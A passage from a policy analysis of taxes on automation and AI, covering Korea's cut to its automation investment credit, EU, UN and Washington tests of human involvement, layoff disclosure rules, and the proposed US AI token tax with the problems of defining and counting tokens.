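| Medium | 5% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Large | 3% | 1% | 2% | 1% |

A company counts as small if it has annual sales below a limit that varies by industry from roughly $72 million to $145 million, has assets below about $450 million, and doesn't belong to a larger group. Medium-sized companies have sales of up to about $270 million.

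Corporate investment was weak after the cut, according to The Nation's *Korea to raise tax credit rate for corporate facility investments, R&D*. In July 2019 the finance ministry proposed the higher rates for 2020, which Samil PwC's *Tax News Flash* (2019) set out. The increase lasted until the end of 2020 for large companies and the end of 2021 for others, according to Deloitte (2020).

According to PwC's *Korea, Republic of*, a single investment credit replaced the automation credit and several others in 2021. The new credit covers business equipment in general, so Korean law stopped treating automation equipment as a separate category three years after the supposed robot tax began. The larger differences in credit rates are now between industries. Invest Korea's *Tax Deductions for Koreans and Foreigners* lists a large company's rate as 1% for general equipment and 15% for equipment used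 in "national strategic technologies", which include semiconductors.

### Why a smaller subsidy works like a tax

For a medium-sized company buying a $100,000 robot, the tax credit reduced the net price to $95,000 until 2017 and to $97,000 from 2018. The company would have faced the same $97,000 price if the government had kept the old credit and charged $2,000 per robot. Either way, a robot that was only just worth buying at $95,000 would no longer be worth buying.

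Braun's calculation also includes the ordinary deductions for the robot, at a corporate tax rate of 24% and a discount rate of 5%. With these included, the robot's cost rises from about $75,500 to $77,500, or 2.6%. But even the 3% credit was worth more than 40% bonus depreciation by this calculation, because companies receive the credit on top of the usual deductions. Most of the models of wage gaps supported a small tax on robots. Korea moved in that direction by reducing its subsidy, but did not eliminate it.

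The two policies differ beyond this purchase decision. An annual robot tax would also fall on robots already in the factory, whereas a smaller credit affects only new ones. A company that makes a loss would still owe a robot tax, but it can't use a credit until it has taxable profits, and in Korea an unused credit expires after five years. A government also can't cut a credit below zero, so Korea could not have used this method to charge anything like the 10.15% automation tax that Acemoglu and colleagues calculated for the United States.

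### Did companies buy fewer robots?

Faivre and Cen cite one evaluation of the cut, *The Welfare Effects of a Robot Tax* (Kang, Lee and Quach, 2024). It uses Korean tax returns to compare companies, mainly by whether their revenue was above or below the thresholds for the credit. According to Braun's summary, affected companies adopted fewer robots and shifted somewhat toward labor. Among companies with revenue between 50 and 200 billion won, employment rose by about 3.8% and earnings per worker fell. Faivre and Cen read the paper as suggesting that the policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. The government saved money on the credit, so the relevant cost of each job is the production that companies gave up.

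The other evaluation is by Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, with a fuller version in Braun's thesis. It covers 2014 to 2021 and combines the robot industry's own count of installations in 31 Korean industries with the accounts of individual companies. The results for robots are large:

- Industries with many affected companies installed about 76% fewer robots after the cut, relative to industries with few.
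- Korean industries installed about 30% fewer than the same industries in Japan, which also uses many robots and has a similar income per person. A second statistical method also gave a fall, but one too imprecise to rule out zero.

A 30% fall is large for a price rise of 2% or 3%, but Braun considers it broadly in line with earlier research on bonus depreciation. In the United States, Zwick and Mahon found that raising the bonus by 20 percentage points increased investment in eligible equipment by 10% to 17%, and later studies by Curtis and co-authors and by Garrett and co-authors also found increases. Eichfelder and co-authors found that ending a 40% bonus reduced investment by 17% to 20%. By Braun's figures, a 40% bonus is worth about $1,800 on a $100,000 machine, slightly less than the $2,000 that Korean companies lost. The Korean response is therefore comparable to these estimates, though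 it is at the high end and probably reflects other factors too.

The state of the Korean economy may have distorted the comparison with Japan. In 2019 the central bank lowered its growth forecast for the year to 2.2%, and a slowdown that hit Korean factories harder than Japanese ones would look like an effect of the credit cut. The government also cut research credits for large companies and the credit for safety equipment at about the same time. The study counts 2020 as a year under the cut, although medium-sized companies were getting 5% again by then. Counting 2020 this way weakens the comparison with Japan but affects comparisons within Korea less, because small companies' credit had also risen and their advantage was larger than ever.

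### Did they hire more people?

To study employment, Braun matched affected companies with similar unaffected ones and followed both sets. The two sets could be similar in size because whether a company counted as small often depended on whether it belonged to a corporate group. The accounts don't record robot purchases, so the study uses investment in all fixed assets.

| Change at affected companies, relative to unaffected ones | All | Older and larger | Younger and smaller |
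|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, as a share of total assets | −2.8 points | No clear change | −5.5 points |
| Number of employees | No clear change | About +4% | No clear change |
| Total staff costs | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Braun splits the companies by age and size because young, small companies usually find it harder to raise money. On Braun's reading, those companies invested less when the credit shrank. The older and larger ones bought other equipment instead of robots and hired more people. The new jobs were probably low-paid, since headcount rose but staff costs did not clearly rise. The summary of the 2025 version says that affected companies increased employment, but the full results support this only for the older and larger half.

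There is reason to doubt that the cut in the credit caused the whole drop in investment. In the tax returns that Kang and colleagues studied, only about 5% of small companies and almost 25% of large ones used the credit. If only a quarter of the affected companies had any reason to react, they would have had to reduce investment by about 11% of their assets to lower the average by 2.8 points. The average company in the sample invested only 6% of its assets in a year. Companies that claim the credit surely invest more than that, but it is hard to see how they could have cut so much.

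Operating profit at the older and larger companies rose by about 19% relative to the comparison group, and sales by about 6%. Braun concludes that the old credit had led these companies to buy robots they didn't need. A company might well accept a lower pre-tax profit to get a credit, but not by more than the credit is worth. For companies that used it, the credit was worth at most about 15% of the tax bill, or less than 4% of profit at a 24% tax rate. Unless managers had badly misjudged the value of their robots, most of the 19% rise must have another cause. Companies whose sales are growing for some other reason also hire, so that growth may explain part of the 4% rise in employment.

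Braun also tries to trace the higher sales and profits back to changes in investment. This can't work for the older and larger companies, because the cut hardly changed how much they invested. The F-statistic, which measures how strongly the cut predicts investment, is 0.19 for these companies, and economists generally want at least 10.

The finding that companies bought fewer robots therefore seems fairly reliable, but the size of the drop is uncertain. The evidence that they replaced robots with workers is weaker. Two studies using different methods found employment gains of about 4%, but each only in part of its sample, and Braun's data never show the same company buying fewer robots and hiring more people. Braun also warns that Korea may be unusual. It had 1,000 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2021, seven times the world average, so giving up a few may have done less harm there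 than it would elsewhere.

### Why cheaper equipment can also create jobs

A Japanese study suggests the opposite. *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) examined a Japanese tax credit for productivity-enhancing equipment and found that eligible companies adopted more robots. According to the study's Japanese abstract, those that did had no fewer workers immediately afterwards, and had more workers and higher sales one to three years later.

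Both results are possible because cheaper machines can reduce the number of workers needed per part while increasing the number of parts sold. Suppose a factory has 100 workers, and a subsidy leads it to buy machines that would let 98 people make the same number of parts. The parts become cheaper to make, so the factory can lower its price. If sales rise by 6%, it needs 104 workers. If they rise by only 1%, it needs 99. The result depends on how strongly customers respond to the price, and on whether the machines take over workers' tasks or mainly let the factory make new things. In Finland, Hirvonen and co-authors found that companies that received a subsidy for new technology mostly used it to produce new types of output.

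But the factory may have won its extra customers from competitors, who then need fewer workers. A study that follows only the companies that bought robots will miss those losses. It may also attribute growth to robots that would have happened anyway, because companies that expect more orders often buy machines. The Japanese result shows that a company can add both robots and workers, but not that the tax credit raised employment in Japan. The same caution applies to the opposite result in a Bank of Korea study of 8,771 companies, where the change in employment was about 2% lower at those that introduced robots (Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption*). That study and Jeong and Jo's *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Employment and Wages* both found that Korean companies adopting AI tended to add jobs, but neither tested the effect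 of a tax or a credit.

An opinion article in The Korea Times (2025) predicts that automation will create enough new demand for labor across the economy and calls for a 10% investment credit instead of taxes on robots or tokens.

### What a list of machines can identify

Korea never had to define automation in general, because the old credit came with a list of eligible equipment. The list included:

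- robot controllers and machines that follow numerical instructions
- automatic warehouses and loading systems
- equipment for etching silicon wafers and for winding wire
- machines that spin fiber at 6,000 meters a minute or more
- computers, printers and modems for designing products
- software for handling orders, deliveries and sales.

An official can check most of these against an invoice or a technical manual, so for factory equipment the list settled who qualified. But like the US deductions, it ignored a machine's effect on jobs. A design computer that made an engineer more productive earned the same percentage credit as a warehouse system that replaced a dozen porters, and the "robot tax" made both more expensive.

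Lists of eligible equipment also go out of date, so the 2019 proposal had to add advanced equipment for making medicines and for logistics. The 2021 reform instead covered all general tangible business assets except those the rules exclude, as the finance minister explained in Asia Business Daily. That leaves fewer things to define, but disputes remain. In December 2021, a ruling denied the new credit to a company that had installed solar panels to save on electricity bills, according to Deloitte (2022).

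Software is harder to list. The old list could include a program for handling orders because the program had only that use. A general-purpose AI model has many uses, and the invoice doesn't show how the company uses it, as with the phone company's model. A company that rents the model by the month also acquires no equipment, so an investment credit would normally not apply. Korea does give some credits for AI as a technology, but its rules place AI under five broad groups, which leaves companies unsure what qualifies, according to SeoulTech's *인공지능 연구개발, 투자 촉진을 위한 합리적 지원 방안 검토*, a study of how to support AI investment.

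An actual tax on automation would also give companies a reason to keep their machines off the list. Korea's list was used to grant a credit, so companies had to show that their machines counted as automation and had reason to supply the evidence. Under a tax, they would want to show the opposite, and the tax office would have to find the evidence itself, which would make the list harder to apply.

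## Legal tests that try to identify automated work

Korea's list identified automation by the machine a company bought. A legal test can also depend on how much people contribute to a service, whether anyone lost a job, or whether the software counts as AI. Tax authorities in the European Union and Washington State have used tests of human involvement for years to classify services in which people and software share the work, though neither wrote its test to protect jobs.

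Suppose a contractor answers customers' emails for a phone company. Its 100 agents each cost $30 an hour and take ten minutes to write a reply. The contractor then starts using a language model that drafts a reply in six seconds for five cents, which a person checks and approves in one minute. Ten people can now do the work of 100. This would not count as automation under several of the legal tests, though most people would call it that.

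### Minimal human intervention

When a business sells a service to a consumer in another EU country, the VAT generally goes to the seller's country. For "electronically supplied services", it goes to the consumer's country instead. According to the European Commission's *Indicative list of electronically supplied services*, the supply of such a service must be "essentially automated and involving minimal human intervention", and impossible without information technology. The test therefore determines which country's VAT rate applies, but does not itself set a higher rate for automated services.

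Member states asked for more examples because the borderline cases were difficult. The European Commission's *VAT 2015* (2017) gives Commission staff's opinion on a series of them.

| Automated | More than minimal human intervention |
|---|---|
| Software adapts a contract template to the buyer's answers | A person also checks the contract before delivery |
| Software analyzes a patient's blood sugar readings and sends alerts | Medical staff help to analyze the readings |
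| Customers download knitting patterns | The designer emails each pattern to the customer |
| Customers watch an online seminar | Customers can also put questions to the speaker |

The knitting patterns are the oddest pair, because the designer does all the creative work in advance in both cases and only has to press "send" in the second. But the examples follow a principle that the EU's VAT Committee had already agreed. Human work counts if each individual sale requires it, while setting up, maintaining and repairing the system does not. Commission staff added that a seller who promises individual feedback exceeds minimal intervention even if the customer never asks for any, and that a service stays automated if the software passes only exceptional problem cases to a person, for example 1% of cases or fewer.

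The phone company's contractor resembles the seller whose staff check each contract. If a government used the EU's wording to define an automation tax, the contractor would be exempt as long as a person approved every reply, even though AI had replaced nine tenths of the labor. The wording doesn't require the person to change anything or to spend a minimum amount of time on a reply. Commission staff say that authorities should take abusive practices into account, but an inspector would struggle to tell whether someone had considered a reply carefully or approved it without thinking.

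Sellers of consumer services already have a reason to add such a step. A Luxembourg company that sells a €100 contract template to a Hungarian consumer has to charge Hungary's standard VAT rate of 27% if the service is automated, but only Luxembourg's 17% if a person checks each contract. The company saves money if each check costs less than the €10 difference.

The UN's model tax treaty, which countries use as a template for negotiations, has a similar test for a different purpose. Its Article 12B lets a country tax foreign companies on services that require "minimal human involvement from the service provider". The commentary in the UN Tax Committee's *Tax consequences of the digitalized economy* (2021) suggests a modest rate of 3% or 4% of the payments. A company can instead choose to pay the country's ordinary rate on 30% of its estimated profit there. Under this option, a company with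 $1 million in sales, a 20% profit margin and a 25% tax rate would owe $15,000, compared with $30,000 under a 3% tax on payments.

Article 12B lists search engines, social media, online games and cloud computing among its examples. Few of these replaced paid human work, so the article would be a poor guide to worker displacement. A large minority of the committee objected that the definition was unclear and would lead to long disputes. As of April 2025, the accounting firm KPMG (2025) knew of no treaty that had adopted the article.

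AI has made the definition harder to apply. At a committee meeting in March 2026, participants pointed out that services using AI involve people to varying degrees, and the officials leading the work confirmed that the definition needs a review, according to Regfollower (2026). The latest edition of the model treaty has a new Article 12AA that covers payments for any service, according to the Tax Justice Network's *How the UN model tax treaty shapes the UN tax convention* (2025), so a country that uses it doesn't have to decide what is automated. But the older definition remains in a draft protocol to a separate UN tax convention, which the Tax Justice Network's *Submission to Workstream II on Cross Border Services fifth session* (2026) discusses.

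### Washington's 50% rule

Washington State charges sales tax on digital automated services, which its law defines as "any service transferred electronically that uses one or more software applications". That definition could cover almost any office work sent by email, so until October 2025 the law excluded services that consisted mainly of human effort, provided the effort began after the customer's request.

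A rule published by the Washington State Legislature (2024) explained how to calculate the human share:

*H = ½ · (human time / total time + human cost / total cost)*

Human cost includes wages and benefits, and total cost adds software, computers and hosting. The exclusion applied if *H* was above 50%. In one of the rule's examples, a company protects its clients' reputations by using software to search the internet for harmful posts, and employees then contact the websites' owners. People account for 20% of the time and 60% of the cost, so *H* is 40% and the company had to charge sales tax. The exclusion did cover an engineer's report written at a client's request, even if the client received it electronically.

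Businesses had trouble meeting the test. One company sold certificates that prove a website's identity, and its employees verified every customer before issuing one. But in 2016 the state's revenue department found that human effort made up too little of the cost, according to the Sales Tax Institute's *Taxpayer Providing Digital Certificates Does Not Qualify for Human Effort Exclusion* (2018). The research company Gartner argued that the exclusion covered its online library of reports, but a court held that the library was an automated service, according to the accounting firm Aprio. People write such reports, but mostly before any particular customer asks for them.

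The formula gives stranger results for AI because a language model uses so little time and money. The next table applies it to the phone company's contractor. In this example, a minute of the model's time and a minute of a person's time both cost 50 cents, so the time and cost shares are equal.

| How the contractor replies | Human minutes per 100 replies | AI minutes per 100 replies | Human share, *H* |
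|---|---|---|---|
| Agents write every reply | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| AI drafts, a person approves every reply | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| AI drafts, a person approves one in ten | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| AI drafts, a person approves one in a hundred | 1 | 10 | 9% |

If a person approves every reply, the formula counts the service as 91% human effort, even though AI has eliminated 90% of the human work. This happens because the formula compares people with the software they now use, not with the number of people who did the job before. So the human percentage rises as the model gets faster and cheaper.

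A fixed threshold also makes the tax cheap to avoid. A contractor that approves one reply in ten has an *H* of exactly 50%, which isn't enough for the exclusion. Approving 11 replies in every 100 raises *H* to 52% and costs another 50 cents. If the contractor charges $1 per reply and the sales tax is 10%, the phone company then saves $10 on every 100 replies. The contractor's own tax on its receipts goes up by about $1, because Washington taxes receipts from services at a higher rate than retail sales.

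The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the contractor switches to a more careful model that takes two minutes and costs 60 cents to draft each reply, and a person still approves all of them. People now account for a third of the time and 45% of the cost, so *H* falls to 39% and the service becomes taxable, even though the human work hasn't changed. Washington's rule let either the taxpayer or the department ask for another method if the formula gave an unfair result, but that would have meant arguing over individual cases.

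### Repealing the test did not remove the line

Washington repealed the human-effort exclusion for most sales from October 1, 2025, along with exclusions for advertising, live presentations and data processing. The human-effort exclusion still applies only to sales between affiliated companies, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 5814* (2025). The repeal was meant to raise revenue. In a House bill, the Legislature said that sales taxes were reaching a shrinking share of the economy as it moved toward services, and that the exclusions had not changed since 2009. State officials expected the law to raise $1.147 billion in its first two years. But Makings (2025) reports in *There are many unanswered questions about the bill* that they called the effect of ending the human-effort exclusion "indeterminate", which Makings thought might leave a very large gap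 in the estimate.

Without the exclusion, the definition could have covered every lawyer who emails a document. The Washington Department of Revenue concluded that legislators had not intended this, and set a new test in its *Interim guidance statement regarding changes made by ESSB 5814 to DAS exclusions* (2025). A professional service remains exempt from sales tax if software merely delivers the result. The factors include whether the client uses the software to do the work and whether the firm charges for the software or markets it as a product.

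| Legal service in the guidance | Price | Sales tax |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer drafts a will with the firm's own software and delivers it through an online portal | $1,000 | No |
| The client drafts a will with the same software, and a lawyer reviews and revises it | $500 | Yes |
| AI answers a client's legal question, and a lawyer takes over if it can't | $200 | Yes |

In the first two rows, the same lawyer and the same software could produce the same will, but the tax depends on who operates the software. At a combined rate of 10%, the client who writes the first draft pays $50 in tax, while the client who leaves everything to the lawyer pays none. The law firm also pays sales tax on the software it buys, however it is used, which is the kind of tax on business inputs that Korinek and Lockwood advise against.

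The phone company's contractor probably has to charge sales tax now whether human agents or AI write its replies, since either way the replies are produced with software and sent electronically. The tax no longer favors people over AI for this service or distinguishes automated work from human work. Professional services that combine AI with human review are harder to classify. Permanent guidance was still pending in September 2026, when *Washington’s Expanded Definition of Digital Automated Services* (Higgins, 2026) called AI perhaps the clearest example of the uncertainty businesses face.

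The 50% rule may come back. A 2026 law repeals most of the new service taxes from January 2029, and VATupdate's *Washington Updates Sales Tax* (2026) reports that it restores the exclusions for automated services other than advertising. But the law also creates an income tax on millionaires, and if the courts strike that tax down, the whole law becomes void (Washington State Legislature, *Final Bill Report ESSB 6346*, 2026).

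### Asking employers why they cut jobs

A tax on layoffs caused by automation would more closely target the harm in the models of Falk and Tsoukalas and of Beraja and Zorzi. But it is hard to prove that automation caused a layoff, and the employer usually knows the cause best.

Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers filing mass layoff notices whether technology or automation contributed to the layoffs. By early 2026, none had answered yes. AI may have caused few mass layoffs in New York during that time, or employers may have been reluctant to admit it, and there is no way to tell which from the forms. Taxing employers that answer yes would make honest answers even less likely.

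Members of Congress want wider disclosure. Osmonbekov describes a bill that would make large employers and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. A bipartisan Senate bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor. Both bills would need a way to decide which layoffs qualify, even though neither would tax them.

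That is difficult even when employers are honest. Suppose the contractor loses a quarter of its orders in the same year that it adopts an AI tool that cuts the labor needed for each reply by a fifth. It goes from 100 agents to 60. If an official starts with the lost orders, they reduce the agents needed from 100 to 75, and AI accounts for the other 15 of the 40 lost jobs. If the official starts with AI, it reduces the agents needed from 100 to 80, so AI accounts for 20. A law that counted every layoff in which AI was a substantial factor might include all 40. At $10,000 per job, the charge would be $150,000, $200,000 or $400,000, depending on the method.

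Employers could also cut jobs without layoffs. If a third of the contractor's agents quit every year and it replaced none of them, it would have about 30 left after three years without laying anyone off. The phone company could also move its business to a start-up that has used AI from the beginning. The old contractor would then dismiss its agents because it had lost a client, the start-up would have nobody to dismiss, and the phone company's own staff would stay the same. All three companies could truthfully say they had laid off nobody because of AI.

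Governments could charge employers for every layoff, whatever its cause. US states already do something similar with unemployment insurance, where an employer generally pays a higher tax rate if its former workers claim more benefits, regardless of why they lost their jobs. A charge on every layoff would cover the contractor's 90 layoffs without proof that AI caused them. It would also apply to a company that was shrinking because its customers had left, and it might discourage hiring, since every new employee could later lead to a charge. A layoff charge, with or without a requirement to prove the cause, would miss the agents who quit and the start-up that never hired any. The House bill to tax tokens ties its rate to national unemployment, so it doesn't require anyone to determine why a particular worker lost a job.

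### Definitions of robots and AI

Engineers and regulators have defined robots and AI, but not for tax purposes. The international standard for industrial robots describes a reprogrammable machine that handles objects and moves along at least three axes. That definition works for counting robots in factories, but as a tax rule it would exempt all software, as well as a two-axis machine that did the same simple job as a three-axis robot.

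The EU's AI Act broadly defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The contractor's language model fits this definition, but so does a spam filter that learns from the messages it blocks. A telephone menu that follows fixed rules probably doesn't, although such menus took over work from receptionists.

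Faivre and Cen describe further problems with deciding which companies a tax on AI developers should cover. It is unclear whether the contractor would become a developer if it trained its model on old emails. If so, it could avoid the tax by using the model as sold, which might produce worse replies. A law could cover only large models, but lawmakers would have to decide whether to measure size by the model itself, its training data, the computing power used to train it or the company's revenue. Companies could then make small changes to stay below the threshold. If the tax covered everything an AI company did, the company could split into several specialized firms. If it covered only AI-related activities, companies would label as few activities as possible as AI-related.

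Faivre and Cen suggest two ways around these definitions. One is to tax quantities that are easier to observe, such as unusually high profits, spending on AI services or the electricity that data centers use. They acknowledge that these quantities may have little to do with the harm.

In the contractor's case, they would be far too small to matter. A reply cost $5 when an agent wrote it and now costs 55 cents, of which 5 cents is for the model. A 10% tax on the model's price would add half a cent. The contractor would go back to agents only if the tax exceeded 8,900% of the model's price. A much lower rate could still deter companies for which AI is barely worth the price, or those that use it heavily to assist their workers.

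Faivre and Cen also suggest relying on how companies market themselves. If a company advertised an AI product, the government could tax all of its data-center activity. Companies often want customers to know they use AI, so they would supply much of the evidence themselves. The tax would also discourage exaggerated claims.

But a company would keep calling its product AI only while the label was worth more than the tax. The contractor could truthfully advertise "fast support, checked by people" without mentioning AI. A competitor that advertised AI while people wrote most of the replies would owe the tax, though it had replaced hardly anyone. Statements to investors might be better evidence, because a company that has told its shareholders how much AI saved on wages can't easily tell the tax office the opposite. That would work mainly for companies with outside shareholders, and they could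 also make their statements vaguer once those statements affected their taxes.

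## The proposed US tax on AI tokens

A bill in the US House of Representatives would avoid most of these definitions by taxing companies that sell AI and basing the rate on national unemployment. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044) on August 6, 2026, with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. The bill's official title describes a tax on "artificial intelligence token usage", but at the starting rates it would mostly tax revenue.

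The bill is before the House committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means, according to the official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). Ro Khanna became its fourth Democratic sponsor on August 20. The bill tracker in PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* lists no votes on it. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

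### Who would pay, and on what

According to PRIA, the tax would fall on companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models. Foundation models are general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that the bill defines tokens as discrete units of data. The official record lists the federal statute that defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. If the bill borrows that definition, which is about as broad as the EU's, the tax's reach would depend mostly on which foundation models count as large.

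Each company would calculate two amounts every year and pay the larger one:

*tax = the larger of (token rate × V) and (revenue rate × R)*

*V* is the fair market value of the tokens a company's models process. *R* is what the company receives for AI services, plus certain transactions with affiliated companies. If *R* excluded those transactions, an AI company could license its model to its own advertising business for $1 and report almost no AI revenue.

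The token rate would start at 2% and the revenue rate at 3%. Both would rise when a measure of unemployment called U-4 exceeds 5%. U-4 counts people who are looking for work and people who have stopped looking because they think there are no jobs for them. The tax would begin a year after the bill became law. The Treasury would write the detailed rules with the Commerce and Labor departments, and could suspend the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

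All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, schools, nonprofits and others to hire people in fields such as child care, housing and health. The grants could pay only for jobs in which a person performs the main duties, so the bill does include a small test of whether work is done by a human.

### The tax on $100 million of sales

Suppose a company receives $100 million a year for AI services. The next table shows its tax at the starting rates for different values of the tokens it processes.

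| What the company does | Value of tokens | 2% of token value | 3% of revenue | Tax due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells every token at the market price | $100 million | $2 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Also sells subscriptions that some customers use heavily | $140 million | $2.8 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Also runs a small free chatbot | $150 million | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |
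| Also runs a large free chatbot | $180 million | $3.6 million | $3 million | $3.6 million |

The token calculation matters only if *0.02 × V* exceeds *0.03 × R*, that is, if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. A company that sells tokens at the market price will never reach that point, but one that gives them away easily can. If a software company added AI to its word processor at no extra charge, it might report no AI revenue but would owe $2 million on tokens worth $100 million.

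Casar gave a different reason for using two measures. He told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, that taxing the higher amount would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. But redefinition wouldn't help them much, because the bill taxes the value of tokens, not their number. If a company made its tokens twice as large, it would process half as many, but each would be worth twice as much.

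Casar's explanation fits an earlier version of the idea better. Casar (2026), *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, proposed measuring the number of tokens and the computing power behind them, with a higher rate for AI that big corporations use. Under the bill, a company would gain more by arguing that its tokens have a low market value. Large customers negotiate discounts, and a model that a company uses only internally has no market price.

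A tax on revenue applies whether or not the company makes a profit. Casar sees this as an advantage because employers may lay people off before AI companies become profitable. Ramzanali, who endorsed the bill, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. But a revenue tax can take a large share of a company's profit when margins are thin. If the company in the example had costs of $95 million, the $3 million tax would take 60% of its $5 million profit unless it could raise its prices.

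Casar also wants the tax to offset the payroll tax that an employer saves by automating a job. At the starting rates it would offset very little. Suppose an employer replaces a clerk who earns $50,000 a year with an AI service that costs $5,000 a year. The employer saves $3,825 in payroll tax and pays only $150 more for the service, even if the AI company passes on the whole 3% tax.

Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has proposed a 10% surcharge on tokens, which The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) describes as roughly the rate employers pay in payroll taxes. But the surcharge on a $5,000 AI service would be only $500. When AI costs much less than the worker it replaces, taxing it at the payroll tax rate raises much less money than the payroll tax did.

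### A rate that follows unemployment

Casar told the New York Times that the tax starts low and increases if AI causes significant job loss. If the rates doubled to 4% and 6%, for example, the company with $100 million in sales would owe $6 million.

But unemployment can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. It reached about 10% after the financial crisis of 2008 and nearly 15% in the pandemic. The bill would have raised the tax on AI both times, unless the Treasury had used its emergency power. AI companies would then have faced higher taxes during a recession, although the revenue would have paid for jobs when people needed them most.

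AI could also hurt workers without raising unemployment much. A translator who takes a shop job at half the pay doesn't count as unemployed, and neither does someone who retires early. The bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year to study such effects, including lower pay, shorter hours and more temporary work, but the tax rate would not depend on them.

### Companies that run their own models

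When a company downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and runs it on its own servers, no one sells it any tokens. The bill would then tax the company itself, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). In the same press release, Jacobs describes the bill as taxing certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts. The clause on open-weight models appears to be the only part of the bill that depends on how a company uses AI.

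In the earlier example, the phone company's help desk needs fewer agents because of AI, while its accountants use the same model as an assistant, which doesn't reduce staff costs. Each department might use tokens worth $1 million a year. A company that runs a model for itself has no AI revenue, so the tax would presumably be 2% of the value of the tokens.

| How the company gets the model | Tax on help desk use | Tax on accountants' use |
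|---|---|---|
| Buys access from an AI company | $30,000, paid by the AI company | $30,000, paid by the AI company |
| Runs an open-weight model itself | $20,000 | $0 |

So the bill distinguishes between replacing workers and assisting them only for companies that run open-weight models, and there it has the same difficulties as the legal tests for layoffs. If the accountants get through more work, the company may hire one fewer next year, and an official would have to decide whether that counts as reducing workforce costs. If one server handled requests from both departments, someone would also have to divide the tokens between them.

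The investor Mark Cuban would avoid these questions by exempting open-source models and AI that people run on their own devices. In May 2026 he proposed taxing commercial AI providers less than 50 cents per million tokens, Digital Today reported. But the exemption could encourage large customers to stop buying AI services. If the tax were near 50 cents, a firm that uses a trillion tokens a year would save nearly $500,000 in tax by running an open model itself. It would switch even if running the model cost $300,000 more than the service before tax. Society would lose that $300,000, and the government would collect no token tax from the firm.

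A low percentage tax is less of a problem. If the same tokens cost $2 per million, the firm would spend $2 million on them, and a 3% tax would add $60,000, too little to justify the switch. Small firms could rarely switch under either tax, because they don't use enough tokens to justify the cost of servers and engineers.

The tax office would also have to find the companies that run their own models. In *Position*, the Oxford researchers Irwin, Wu and Barez warn that companies could hide such models from regulators. They suggest studying an international registry of advanced AI chips and hardware that can report how its owner uses it. These records might show that a chip ran a model for 1,000 hours, but not whether the model saved the company any wages. The registry would also miss small models that run on ordinary computers.

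### A fixed charge per token

Cuban's tax would be a fixed charge on each token, unlike the percentages in H.R. 10044. The next table compares the two proposals for two companies that each sell $100 million of tokens, one at a low price and one at a high price. It uses the top of Cuban's range, 50 cents per million tokens.

| | Price of 50 cents per million tokens | Price of $25 per million tokens |
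|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold | 200 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Tax at 50 cents per million | $100 million | $2 million |
| Tax as a share of sales | 100% | 2% |
| Tax under H.R. 10044 at 3% | $3 million | $3 million |

If both companies passed on the fixed charge, the price of the cheap model would double to $1 and the price of the expensive one would rise to $25.50. The expensive model would then cost about 25 times as much as the cheap one, down from 50 times. That would push some customers toward larger models for simple jobs such as sorting mail, even though there is no reason to think the cheap model does more harm to workers.

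If token prices fall, a fixed charge becomes a larger share of the price. The AI Daily Brief summarizes objections from the economist David Friedman, who says that token prices fell about 200-fold a year for two years. A year's fall at that rate would cut a $25 price to 12.5 cents, making the 50-cent tax 400% of the price. The trend may not continue, since the newsletter also reports that prices had started to rise by May 2026. A government could lower the charge whenever prices fell, but that would be close to a percentage tax.

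Because prices per token are so small, it is also easy to propose an enormous tax by accident. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, proposed a fee of a fraction of a cent per token, which the newsletter describes as modest but able to raise meaningful sums. A tenth of a cent per token, for example, is $1,000 per million tokens, or 40 times the price of the expensive model in the table.

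With a fixed charge per token, the tax office wouldn't need to know the price, so the tax would apply equally to free chatbots, discounted services and tokens that a company sells to its own subsidiary. But the office would need a reliable count, which depends on the definition of a token.

### What counts as one token

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while a rare one may be several. Each developer chooses its own vocabulary, so the same contract might be 10,000 tokens in one company's model and 13,000 in another's. With a fixed tax per token, the second company would pay 30% more tax for processing the same contract.

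The differences between languages are larger. According to Friedman's critique, Mandarin needs two to three times as many tokens as English, and some languages with little training data need 10 to 15 times as many. At 50 cents per million tokens, documents that would incur 50 cents in tax in English would incur $1 to $1.50 in Mandarin and up to $7.50 in one of those languages. Customers who pay by the token already pay more to use these languages, and a fixed tax per token would be higher by the same ratio.

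Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the developer may not show it to the user. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 200-token answer, counting the reasoning makes the taxable amount 26 times as large. Taxing this reasoning would discourage reasoning that people could use to check the model, but exempting it would give developers a reason to hide more of it.

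Images are even harder to measure in tokens because the developer decides how many tokens to split a picture into, and some image generators don't produce their output as tokens at all. Lawmakers could set a standard number of tokens per image, but they would have to do the same for audio, video and any new kind of output.

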